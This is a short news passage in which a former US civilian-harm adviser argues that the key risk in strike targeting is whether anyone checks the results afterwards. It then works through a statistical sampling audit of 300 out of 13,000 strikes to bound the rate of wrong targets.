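Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told Newsweek that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a person or a machine decides. Investigators from outside Central Command could take a random sample of 300 of the 13,000 strikes and establish what stood at each site. If all 300 matched the target file, they could be 95% confident that the file was wrong for fewer than about 1% of the strikes, which could still mean up to about 130 wrong targets.
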